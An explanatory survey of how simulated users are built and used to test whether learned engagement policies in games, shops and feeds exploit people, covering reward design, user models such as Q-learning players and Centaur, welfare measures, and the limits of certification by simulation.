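# Using simulated users to test whether a learned engagement policy exploits people

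## What is tested, and why simulated users are used

A learned engagement policy is a rule, learned from data, that chooses what each user of a product gets next in order to raise a measure such as play time, return visits or spending. It may hand out rewards in a game, set discounts in a shop or order the posts in a feed. A policy can raise its measure by giving people more of what they value. It can also do so by exploitation, which means using a weakness in a person's choices in a way that leaves that person worse off by their own considered judgement. Developers and researchers often test such policies on simulated users, which are programs that stand in for people, before or instead of running the policies on real people. Some of these tests can reveal exploitation, but others miss it or wrongly indicate it.

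### A game that schedules bonuses

In a mobile puzzle game, for example, a learned policy might decide after each round whether to give the player a bonus of coins now, and how large, or to hold it back. It bases the choice on the game's log of how many rounds the player has played today, how many they have lost in a row, and how long ago they last got a bonus. The player then starts another round, buys coins, or closes the app. The game logs the response, and the policy scores a point if the player comes back the next day. The loop repeats after the next round.

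Two things in this loop are called "reward" in the technical literature, so they need separate names. The user reward is the coins the player gets. The training reward is the point the policy gets when the player returns the next day. Training pushes the policy to increase this second reward, which the player never sees.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning behind the policies described here, looks beyond the next response. It searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

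$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the training reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. So the policy may pay out a bonus that earns nothing today, if it makes a string of later returns more likely. It may equally withhold a bonus from a player who was about to stop, if the logs show that such players tend to carry on a little longer in hope of one. No term in the sum depends on whether the player is glad afterwards.

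Companies run similar policies. *BCRLSP* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes one in a shopping app owned by Alibaba. Users who check in each day can claim a cash bonus, the policy sets its value, and the training reward is 1 if the user logs in the next day and 0 if not. *FAST-Q* (Agrawal and Pareek, 2025) describes another at Games24x7, a company that runs rummy for real money. This policy sets each player a challenge, with a number of games, a target score and a cash prize for reaching it. The training reward depends on how long the player spends on the challenge, how soon they return after seeing it, and how soon they return after finishing it. The data about each player include the money they have lost. Agrawal and Pareek remark that some players respond to losses by chasing wins, and they mention overspending as a possible effect. But overspending lowers the training reward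 only if the player leaves. This gap is familiar in game analytics, and *Data-Driven Game Development* (Seif El-Nasr and Kleinman, 2020) repeats the warning that models meant to raise spending or keep players from leaving don't account for what a player can afford.

### Replacing the player with a program

A simulated test keeps the policy and the scoring but replaces the player with a program, called the user model. The user model receives what the player would have received, such as a bonus of 50 coins after three losses, and returns a response. It can be anything from a few handwritten rules to a large language model.

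*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial case from ByteDance. The product pays people small bonuses to watch advertisements, and the policy sets each bonus. The team used past logs to fit a user model that predicts how likely a given user is to accept a bonus of a given size and to watch to the end, and how much revenue the advertiser will provide. The model also predicts how the record of the user's recent behaviour will change, because one offer affects the next. Among 100 randomly chosen users, willingness to click began low, rose after a first accepted offer, and then fell as people tired of the offers.

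The team trained its policy on a mixture of real and model-generated responses. It then used a separately fitted scorer to estimate how well each candidate policy would do, and only promising ones went on to an A/B test. An A/B test is a live experiment that randomly assigns real users to one of two versions of a system. In the live tests, the new policy earned 7.96% more net profit per user than an earlier learned policy, and going back to a version trained without the user model lowered profit by 6.56%. These results are good evidence that the user model helped to raise profit, but they are not evidence either way about exploitation, since exploiting people would raise profit too.

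### Why not simply use real players?

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024), a book-length survey of simulated users for search engines, recommender systems and chatbots, reports that companies regard live tests as the most direct and reliable measure of quality. Game companies can run such tests on a large scale. *Personalized games*, for instance, used a large randomised trial in a popular free-to-play mobile game to find out how automatic changes in difficulty affect players' behaviour and revenue. Anyone arguing for simulation has to explain what is wrong with testing every policy this way.

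Part of the answer is speed. A month of bonuses takes a month to try on people, and a busy product has only so many users to divide among experiments. A simulator can run through the same month for thousands of players as fast as the computer allows. The makers of Candy Crush already use a related tool at an earlier stage: a bot plays new levels before release, and according to GamesIndustry.biz's *How King is using AI to speed up development*, it has made reworking a level 50% faster. (The bot tests levels. A policy that reacts to each player is a harder thing to test, because the player's reactions are the whole point.)

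Simulated users also save money. A policy that is still learning has to try out bonuses to see what they do, and Zhao and colleagues would have had to pay for every trial on live users. Chen and colleagues add that a firm that trains on live customers exposes them to an untested policy that may do worse than the one already running.

Simulated users also make an experiment repeatable. A real player who has spent two weeks with one bonus schedule has learned from it, and that affects how they respond to a second. A tester can reset a simulated player to the same state before testing each policy, and can vary one trait, such as patience, while keeping the others fixed. With real people, the closest substitute is to compare two large groups.

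Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that studying a live recommender system usually requires its owner's permission, and that owners rarely give it because the findings might embarrass them. Doing so without permission typically breaches the user agreement. Researchers and regulators outside the company who suspect that the bonus game exploits people may therefore have to build a copy of it.

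Another reason, and the one most relevant to exploitation, is ethical. If a tester suspects that a policy keeps people playing against their own judgement, an A/B test would expose half its subjects to the suspected harm. Simulated players can't be harmed in this way. But as the suspicion of harm grows, it becomes harder to justify the live experiment that would show whether the simulated players behaved like people.

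Some developers choose not to use simulated users. Chen and colleagues chose a method that learns directly from logs because they considered customers' behaviour too complicated to simulate without bias. They then ran live A/B tests.

### Real or simulated, on both sides

An experiment can simulate the policy as well as the player. Carroll and colleagues classify studies of manipulation by whether the system is deployed or simulated, and whether the people it acts on are real or simulated. In the bonus game, each of the four combinations can be used to answer a different question.

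| Type of study | Policy | Players | What it can show about the bonus game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live audit | Deployed | Real | What the running policy does to its actual players, given access to data and a fair comparison |
| Sock puppet audit | Deployed | Simulated | Which bonuses the running policy gives to scripted accounts that behave in different ways |
| Lab-based user study | Simulated | Real | How people respond to a bonus schedule built for the experiment |
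| Lab simulation study | Simulated | Simulated | Whether training for next-day returns produces a policy that uses a weakness present in the user model |

A sock puppet audit could establish, for example, that the game withholds bonuses from accounts on a losing streak, but not that people then play longer than they want to. A lab study might show that they do, but under a bonus schedule that the real game may or may not use. It would take both findings to make a decent case against the game.

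Carroll and colleagues also rate how hard each type of study is on ten counts, and the two extremes, live audits and lab simulations, get nearly opposite ratings. For a live audit, they rate only ecological validity, meaning whether the result holds in real life, as easy. They rate access, scale, long time spans, measurement, choosing a baseline and attributing causes as hard. For a lab simulation, they rate ethics, scale, long time spans and measurement as easy, and only ecological validity as hard. The value of a simulation therefore depends almost entirely on whether the simulated people are enough like real ones.

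A studio that tests its own finished policy before release needs nobody's permission. As in a sock puppet audit, it runs the real policy on simulated players, so it can be sure that it is testing the right policy. It has no more reason than an outsider to assume that those players are realistic, but it has the data to check them.

### False reassurance and false alarm

A simulated test for exploitation can give false reassurance by missing exploitation of real people, or raise a false alarm by showing exploitation that does not occur with real people.

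If the simulated players in the bonus game always stop when they had planned to, the policy gains nothing by withholding a bonus, and the test detects no exploitation. That result is falsely reassuring if real players tend to keep playing in the hope of a bonus. Running the test a million times wouldn't help, because the weakness is in the assumption about how players behave, not in the program.

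A simulated test can raise a false alarm when the user model is wrong. Suppose the logs contain very few large bonuses, and the user model has wrongly extrapolated from them that a large bonus keeps people playing all night. Training will then produce a policy that relies on this error. The simulated players will stay up until morning, while real players would collect the bonus and stop. Such a policy need not harm anyone, but in the simulated test it can look just like one that exploits people. Developers also know this problem as a cause of wasted training. To limit how far a policy can benefit from the model's mistakes, Zhao and colleagues add a penalty that lowers the estimated value of choices that look attractive in the user model but lack support in the real logs.

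### Training, ranking and certifying

How much these errors matter depends on what the simulator is for. Balog and Zhai, following an earlier review by Pietquin and Hastie, say that whoever builds a simulator must state its purpose, because different purposes have different requirements. A simulator can therefore be valid only for a particular purpose, such as training a policy, ranking several policies, or certifying a policy as harmless.

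Training and evaluation require different things of a simulator. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, argue that a simulator for training should act as real users would in each situation, whereas a simulator for evaluation should predict how well a system performs with real users. When they compared simulators of users talking to conversational systems, they found several cases where one simulator did better than another on the training objective but worse on the evaluation objective.

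A simulator can be less accurate if it is only used to rank policies. If a studio has forty candidate bonus policies and wants to know which few deserve a live test, a simulator that scores every policy too high by the same amount will still pick the right ones. Balog and Zhai (2025) have this kind of use in mind when they write, in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, that a simulation can be useful for a specific application without being perfect. They compare this to search engine evaluation, where researchers rank systems using incomplete judgements of which documents are relevant and usually get much the same order as they would with complete judgements.

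Certification depends on the size of the score as well as the order, so a simulator that ranks systems correctly may still be inadequate for it. In a numerical example from Bernard and Balog, two conversational systems score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. One simulator gives them 0.05 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulators rank the systems correctly, but the first simulator gives the second system four times its real score.

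Suppose the same numbers are the shares of players harmed by two bonus policies. With either simulator, a studio could correctly identify the less harmful policy. But suppose the studio has promised to release nothing that harms more than 8% of players. The first simulator ranks the policies correctly, but it estimates that the better one harms 5% of players when the true figure is 10%, so the studio would wrongly release it. If the limit were 12%, the policy should pass, but the studio would reject it based on the second simulator's estimate of 15%.

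Certification is also harder because later tests are less likely to catch a mistake. Balog and Zhai treat simulation as an intermediate stage that narrows down the candidates before tests with real users, which may then reveal a mistake in ranking. But testers are most tempted to rely on a certificate of harmlessness when they would rather not run the live test. Even if an A/B test follows, one that counts next-day returns will not correct the error, because it records players who come back because they can't put the game down as successes.

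Certifying that a policy does not exploit people is also a broader claim than ranking two policies. For ranking, a simulator has to capture the most important differences between the policies, whereas for certification it has to include every weakness the policy could profitably use, in the players who have it, and run long enough for the damage to occur. If a simulated test finds exploitation, the tester at least has a specific pattern to look for in real data, such as bonuses that arrive only when a player is about to quit. A test that finds none covers only the weaknesses in the user model.

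## What a test must measure to count as a test for exploitation

Suppose simulated players in the bonus game play twice as many rounds under a learned policy as under the old one. Exploitation could cause that increase, but so could a better game, so a test for exploitation has to measure something else as well.

### Engagement and steering

If the learned policy gives out twice as many coins, the extra coins may explain part of the rise in play. To control for this, a tester can compare the learned policy with a neutral policy that gives out the same number of coins at random moments. Any extra play that remains is steering, meaning a measured shift in choices towards the policy's target compared with a neutral policy. Steering is the easiest of the candidate measures to get from a simulation, because the simulated player only has to respond to bonuses as a real one would, and the tester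 can put the same player through both policies.

The result depends on which policy counts as neutral. For a recommender system, Carroll and colleagues list several candidates, including random recommendations, newest posts first, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. In the bonus game, comparing the policy with random bonuses isolates the effect of timing, while comparing it with no bonuses shows the effect of the whole scheme. Two testers who choose different neutral policies could therefore correctly report quite different amounts of steering for the same policy.

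Steering people does not always harm them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that learns the best order for a student's maths exercises. Its purpose is to change what the student believes.

European law makes a similar distinction. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which the law firm Wiggin quotes, prohibits a system only if it exploits a vulnerability, materially distorts behaviour, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. One of the European Commission's examples is a game that analyses children's behaviour and gives them "personalised and unpredictable rewards" to encourage excessive play. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the distortion must also go beyond lawful persuasion, which the guidelines associate with transparency and informed consent. A steering score bears on the distortion and leaves the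 harm open. (The Act's vulnerabilities are age, disability and a person's social or economic situation. An ordinary adult's tendency to play one more round isn't on the list.)

### When people choose what they don't want

To measure harm, a tester needs a user model in which a person can make choices that leave them worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents such a model for online platforms. It compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

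In the model, a person consumes items one after another, and two "systems" determine whether they continue. System 1 is impulsive. After each item, it makes the person go straight on to the next with probability $p$, called the content's moreishness. Otherwise system 2, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as what the person really wants.

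System 2 gets an average value $v$ from each item while its interest lasts, and its interest survives each item with probability $q$. Each item also takes time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. So system 2 wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Once it has had enough, system 1 keeps the person there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of these costs $W$ and brings nothing. The expected session length $T$ and the expected net value $S$ are therefore

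$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If the second expression is negative, system 2 foresees the loss and the person never opens the app.

The platform observes $T$ but not $S$. The formulas give the following results when $W$ is 1:

| Content | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Mean session length | Unwanted items | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
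| Interest lasts longer | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Harder to stop, but worth more | 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

All three changes lengthen the average session from 3 items to 5. They also produce the same distribution of session lengths, because $p$ and $q$ affect session length in the same way. No analysis of session lengths could therefore tell the changes apart, however large the dataset. Yet one change more than doubles the net value of a session, and another cuts it by two thirds.

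If the platform keeps making the content harder to stop, sessions lengthen until $p$ reaches 0.8, where the net value is zero. Beyond that, the person quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a net value of zero. They suggest that platforms also track how many people use them, since longer sessions among fewer users are a warning sign. A test can't detect this drop in users if its simulated player always opens the app.

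The "harder to stop" content still leaves the person better off by 1 than having no app. But a policy that moves them there from the starting point uses their difficulty in stopping to get them to consume two more items, and reduces the value they get by 2, which fits the definition of exploitation. The test should therefore compare the learned policy with the neutral policy, because a product can exploit people and still leave them better off than not having it.

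System 2 in this model foresees how long the person will stay, which many people don't. A simpler calculation shows what can happen to them. Suppose each item is worth 2 to a person on reflection, but the time it takes would otherwise be worth 3, so each item leaves them worse off by 1. Under a neutral policy, the session continues after each item with probability 0.5, so the mean length is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 items and the net value is −2. If a learned policy raises the probability to 0.9, the mean length becomes 10 items and the net value −10, so engagement and the loss both rise fivefold.

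If each item were worth 4 instead of 2, the same sessions would bring gains of 2 and 10, but the logs would be identical. A simulated user fitted only to logs can therefore reproduce these sessions perfectly and still give no way to tell whether they did the person any good.

### Measuring the loss

The most direct measure is how much the user loses by their own considered judgement, which corresponds to $S$ in the model. To measure this in a simulated user, a tester has to give it values separate from the rule that produces its choices. The tester can ask real people directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and asking after a change whether they approve of it. The policy may already have changed users by the time they answer the second question, which is a reason to ask the first one early.

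Regret is easier to measure. A tester can ask people how long they meant to stay and subtract that from how long they stayed. A simulated user needs an intended stopping point and a way to overshoot it. But Kleinberg and colleagues warn against treating the lowest regret as the best outcome, since someone who never opens the app has no regret. In the last row of the table, the person sits through three unwanted items instead of one and is still better off than at the start.

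If people try to stop using an app and fail, that is stronger evidence of a weakness, because it shows in what they do. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits on their own social media apps, and the limits took effect the next day. In that group, 89% set limits without being paid to, and social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, compared with the control group. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have had little reason to do if they were content with their use.

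Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and attributed 31% of the participants' social media use to self-control problems, which habit makes worse. They value the loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, but add that people can overuse a product and still benefit a lot from it. The participants were not a representative sample, and the surveys guided them through setting the limits, which probably increased the effect.

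To run the same test in simulation, a tester needs a simulated player that makes a plan before the session, has an impulse that can override the plan, and can set a limit on its own play. The tester then compares how much the limit reduces play under the learned policy and under the neutral one. If the reduction is the same under both, the player has a self-control problem, but the learned policy isn't exploiting it.

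### When does keeping players become addiction?

Seif El-Nasr and Kleinman describe a fine line between keeping players engaged and stimulating addiction, but there is no agreement on where that line is. Lee, Imteyaz and Savage (2025), in *Playing to Pay*, examined 40 of the most popular mobile games in South Korea and found daily login rewards in 38 of them. They argue that these rewards work through loss aversion, because a missed day feels like a loss. But they catalogued the designs and did not measure their effects on players. If a daily reward were enough to prove exploitation, almost every game they examined would be exploitative.

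A medical diagnosis of gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognised in 2019, requires much more than frequent play. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* that a person must have impaired control over gaming, give it priority over other activities, and continue to play despite harmful consequences. The pattern must also cause significant distress or impairment and generally have lasted a year. The American Psychiatric Association's manual still treats the condition as a candidate for inclusion, according to *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks*.

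Critics, many of them media psychologists, consider the evidence too weak for a formal diagnosis of gaming disorder, which the games industry also opposed. Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore which concluded that problem gaming was better understood as a consequence of other conditions, such as mood disorders, than as a disorder of its own. In another study, 60.4% of the people diagnosed had a different diagnostic status a year later, although this may be because the sample included many mild cases. Supporters point to brain studies in which people with gaming disorder resemble those with gambling and substance-use disorders.

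Celia Hodent, a specialist in how players experience games, has argued that there is little evidence of clinical addiction, although some players need help. Seif El-Nasr and Kleinman reply that the clinical term may not fit most of the cases people worry about, and that some players neglect school, work or family whether or not it applies. Takahashi (2026) reports in *Fun or addictive?* that Hodent is now campaigning for an industry code of ethics, and suggests that competition from short videos, betting and AI companions could push game companies towards more addictive features.

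Courts and regulators are already considering claims about addictive design, without waiting for psychiatrists to agree. Allcott and colleagues report that a March 2026 decision, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. According to Curley's *Roblox, Epic Can't Force Arbitration In Gaming Addiction Suit* (2026), a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused in September to send a minor's gaming-addiction suit against Roblox, Epic Games, Microsoft and Mojang to arbitration. The ruling did not decide whether the games did any harm. *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, from PocketGamer.biz, summarises the Commission's preliminary findings, which raise concerns about minors' use at night and how often people reopen the app. A simulated player could show minors' night-time use only if its designer had given it an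 age and a bedtime.

A test for exploitation has to show what the policy adds, so comparing it with a neutral policy matters more than diagnosing players. The test doesn't have to settle the dispute about diagnosis. A policy that keeps a million people playing for twenty minutes longer than they wanted to exploits them even if none of them becomes ill, and a player may have gaming disorder that the game's bonus policy did nothing to cause.

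### The designer writes in the harm

All these measures of loss are circular, because a simulated player has no welfare except what its designer wrote in. In the example above, the loss of 10 followed from the designer's decision to make an item worth 2 and the time worth 3. A real player, by contrast, can think an evening was wasted even if nobody planned for it. A test can therefore miss a harm just as it can miss a weakness. If the designer counts wasted time but not money, a policy that gets players to overspend will pass.

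*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) simulates travellers who receive suggestions about where to go, and measures how often and how badly the suggestions harm them. It calculates harm from a formula for the value of each activity, which the researchers specified beforehand. This is a reasonable way to compare recommenders if the formula is right, but it can't detect a harm that the formula leaves out.

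The definition of the outcome can matter as much as the user model. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate a simulation of whether recommender systems make people's behaviour more alike than an ideal recommender would. The original researchers had compared pairs of users whose tastes the algorithm estimated to be similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes instead, a difference of one line in hundreds of lines of code. Under the original definition, every recommender made behaviour more alike than the ideal one did. Under the new definition, which was also reasonable, two of the main algorithms made it less alike. A test for exploitation can have the same problem. The last two rows of the table are equally bad if judged by unwanted items, but if judged by net value, one is a harm and the other an improvement.

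Defenders of simulation reply that an explicit model at least lets others see and change its assumptions. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) presents this as a strength, because researchers can build in a wide range of assumptions about users and study the system under each. An A/B test that counts return visits as success also relies on an assumption about welfare, usually an unwritten one.

The reply works well for the ten-item session. If a tester reruns the session with different item values, the policy harms the person when an item is worth less than 3 to them and helps when it is worth more. The simulation can't determine which is true, but it narrows the concern to whether real players would rather have spent the time on something else, which testers can ask them.

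A user model also doesn't have to be realistic in every respect to be useful. Winecoff and colleagues defend deliberately simple simulations with the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which a single preference about neighbours can divide a whole town. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) likewise recommends specially designed test users to probe extreme cases. If a designer gives simulated players one weakness, such as playing on in hope of a bonus, and a policy trained only for next-day returns learns to use it, the designer has learned that this training can lead a policy to use a weakness without being programmed to.

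But rerunning a model with a hundred different values for an evening of the user's time will not give its simulated users a weakness that the designer never thought of. Assumptions are also harder to inspect than the reply suggests. Winecoff and colleagues needed months to replicate two simulations from detailed descriptions, and small choices in the code often had surprisingly large effects. They also compared four simulations of "filter bubbles", in which users see an ever narrower range of content. The narrowing was attributed to the users in the two simulations that built biases into them, and to the algorithms in the two that did not. The simulations differed in so many other ways that nobody can tell whether the biases explain the different findings.

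### Asking the simulated player

Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people got what they wanted, even when real people report it. This limits what a tester can learn by asking simulated players whether they are glad they played. Using a large language model as the player might avoid the circularity, because it can produce an answer that no designer wrote in, but that answer would still only measure satisfaction.

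*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested whether satisfaction ratings track success for customer service agents, where a program can check whether the agent did what the customer needed. Three people independently rated 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfactory, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A satisfactory rating therefore did not predict success, and neither did the raters' view of whether the customer would come back. Ratings from two language models had the same problem, because they correlated with the human ratings at about 0.85 and 0.83. The problem also appeared when people rated their own sessions with an AI maths tutor, rather than other people's conversations. In 38.7% of the sessions they scored at least 8 out of 10, the resulting answer was wrong.

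Better simulators won't solve this by themselves, because even a perfect simulator of human ratings would be wrong wherever the humans are wrong. They are still useful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that language models playing users tend to be too positive. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulated ratings with those that people gave in 909 real conversations, and found that specially trained simulators came closer to the human ratings than models that had only received instructions.

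Bodhwani and colleagues got better results from a language model that saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and judged whether the agent had resolved the problem. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% overall. The system records whether a refund went through, but a game has no record of whether an evening was well spent. The nearest substitute is to compare what real players said they wanted before they started with what they then did.

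## How simulated players and users are built, and what they have been checked against

A studio would use its logs to build a few thousand simulated players for the bonus game, each a program that plays rounds, collects bonuses and stops playing. How the studio builds these programs determines which weaknesses the simulated players can have.

### From logs to a population

The builder first chooses the user model's input variables. In the bonus game, these might be the rounds played today, the losses in a row and the rounds since the last bonus (together $x$), plus the bonus now on offer ($a$). The response $y$ is 1 if the player starts another round and 0 if they stop. A variable that the builder leaves out can't affect the simulated player. For example, if nobody recorded when players meant to stop, a model fitted to the log can't represent a player who keeps playing past that point.

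The builder then needs a response model, which gives the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x, a)$ of each response. Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers, such as how much a bonus of 50 coins raises the chance of another round. The usual method is to pick the values that make the logged responses most probable. For players $i$ and decisions $t$, this means maximising the log-likelihood

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{it} \mid x_{it}, a_{it}).$$

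Researchers often reverse the sign of this quantity and average it over decisions, so that lower is better. A model that gives every actual response a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives 80% scores 0.22.

If $\theta$ is the same for everyone, all the simulated players have the same tendencies. Suppose half of all real players always carry on after a loss and half never do. A single average model gives everyone a 50% chance of carrying on, so only one simulated player in eight carries on through three losses in a row, when half of the real ones would. The builder can avoid this by drawing each simulated player's traits from a distribution, but then has to estimate that distribution from the data or guess it.

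The policy then picks a bonus based on the simulated player's record. The model draws a response at random from its probabilities, and that response becomes part of the record the policy uses to pick the next bonus. At the end, the tester averages the outcomes over the population and compares them with those from a run of the neutral policy on the same players.

### Rules written by hand

A builder can also write the response model down without fitting it to anything. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *SARDINE*, do this for recommender systems. Each simulated user has a random set of interests covering three to five topics, and each item covers two or three. The chance of a click depends on how well the item matches the user's interests and how far up the list it appears. Two further rules make the user change over time. After too many recent clicks on one topic, the user gets bored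 and clicks on nothing for a few steps. Each click also moves the user's interests towards the clicked items, by the formula

$$e \leftarrow \omega e + (1-\omega)\,\bar{e}_{\text{clicked}},$$

where $e$ is the list of interests, $\bar{e}_{\text{clicked}}$ is the average of the items clicked, and a smaller $\omega$ makes the user easier to influence.

This formula gives a policy something to influence, and a tester can switch it off to see how the policy's behaviour changes. But a bored user always comes back after a fixed number of steps, so no policy can drive one away permanently, and the simulator doesn't model any way a click could leave the user worse off. Deffayet and colleagues offer the simulator as a way to find out when a learning method fails. They say that they have no intention of simulating the human mind, and that good results in a simulator guarantee nothing on a live system.

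Gray, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Player Modeling via Multi-Armed Bandits*, built simulated players from rules and some real data. They were preparing a study in which people would see four other people's profiles each day and choose one to look at. The comparison was meant to motivate them to exercise. A bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks from a few options and shifts towards whichever has worked best, would decide whether the profiles showed people who walked more than the user, people who walked less, or two of each. The researchers had many bandit algorithms to choose from and only 21 days to learn about each person, so they first compared the algorithms on simulated players.

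The simulated players' daily steps came from a distribution fitted to public Fitbit data, and their reactions to other people's steps followed rules. A player who would have walked $s$ steps but sees a more active person, who walked $c$, walks $s + u(c - s)$ instead. With $u = 0.3$, a player on course for 6,000 steps who sees someone with 10,000 walks 7,200. A similar rule with its own strength, $d$, makes players walk more after seeing someone less active. Gray and colleagues gave every simulated player the same values, $u = 0.3$ and $d = 0.6$, and left it to future work to find which values match real people's behavior.

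They ran up to 50 million simulated trials per algorithm and then tested the best performer on real people, 48 of whom completed the study. Self-reported motivation rose by 0.111 points per session on a five-point scale for those who had the algorithm and by 0.013 for those who got random profiles, a barely statistically significant difference. The difference in steps was not significant. This is modest evidence that the chosen algorithm beats random choice. It doesn't show that the simulation ranked the algorithms correctly, because the other algorithms were never tested on real people.

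### Players that learn

Psychologists have more systematic rules for how people learn from rewards, and Q-learning is a standard one. The simulated player keeps a table of expectations, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total user reward it expects if it takes action $a$ (say, playing on) in situation $s$. After each action it receives a user reward $r$, arrives in a new situation $s'$, and updates the entry:

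$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

The bracket contains the surprise, which is the reward just received plus the best the player can now expect, minus what it expected before. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the surprise goes into the new expectation, and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards. These rewards are all user rewards. The training reward, which the policy pursues using the same kind of mathematics, does not enter the player's table.

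With one situation and no looking ahead, the update becomes $V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$, known as the Rescorla-Wagner rule. A second formula turns expectations into choices, by giving option $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta V_j}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the player pick the better option more consistently.

Suppose a round with a bonus is worth 1 to a simulated player, a round without one is worth 0, stopping is always worth 0.4, and $\beta$ is 2.5. A player that expects 0.75 from a round plays on with a probability of 71%. The policy then withholds the bonus twice. If the learning rate is 0.5, the player's expectation drops to 0.19 and the probability of playing on drops to 37%. If the learning rate is 0.1, they drop only to 0.61 and 63%. A policy trained to increase play could therefore learn to give bonuses generously at first and then withhold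 them from slow learners. This strategy isn't written into the simulated player, but it depends on the learning rate the designer chose.

The simple rule also tends to get the effect of irregular bonuses wrong. A simulated player that follows it expects more bonuses if it got one after every round than if it got one after half the rounds, so it keeps playing longer once the bonuses stop. Experiments with animals and people have usually found the opposite, that irregular rewards make behaviour more persistent. A test that relied on this player could give false reassurance about unpredictable bonuses, even if the rule fitted the rest of the log well.

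### Networks trained on choices

A neural network can replace the formula, so that researchers don't have to guess the rule. It takes the history as input and outputs a probability for each response, and training typically maximises the same likelihood. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, cite a network trained on about 13,000 risky choice problems that picked up regularities all 21 existing theories had missed. Researchers have also used such networks to design reward schedules for people.

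The best-known attempt to do this for human choices in general is Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by further training Llama 3.1, a large language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. On participants held back from training, Centaur scored 0.44 on the measure described above, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Centaur's score corresponds to giving a person's actual choice a probability of roughly 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models.

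A model can predict well and still be a poor simulated player. Suppose someone plays 20 rounds and then stops. A model that always predicts another round is right about 19 of the 20 decisions, but a simulated player built on it never stops. In prediction, the model is given the person's actual choices from the log, so its mistakes don't carry forward, whereas in simulation its only history is its own responses. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that a simulator has to pass a test in which it runs on its own responses.

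Centaur was run on its own choices in three tasks. In one, the option that usually paid out switched halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that had stopped paying. Llama without the extra training predicted choices less well but switched more convincingly. The comparison data for this task came from a learning model, so the result is stronger evidence that Centaur failed to adapt than that it differs from people. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

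Binz and colleagues had also simulated the third task, the horizon task, but the two teams reached different conclusions. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues looked at the share of good choices on each trial and found that Centaur didn't reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left. Both results can be right, because two players can finish with the same total after playing very differently. In a test for exploitation, the pattern within a session usually matters most, since the harm may occur in the last ten rounds.

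Critics also dispute what Centaur bases its predictions on. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. They conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of answers, although it did better with the full text. Oh and Gobet defend models of this type against that criticism. They hid what participants saw and the feedback they got, leaving only the choices and the layout of the text. This eliminated 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed their predictions below chance, which would not have happened if past choices were enough to predict the next one.

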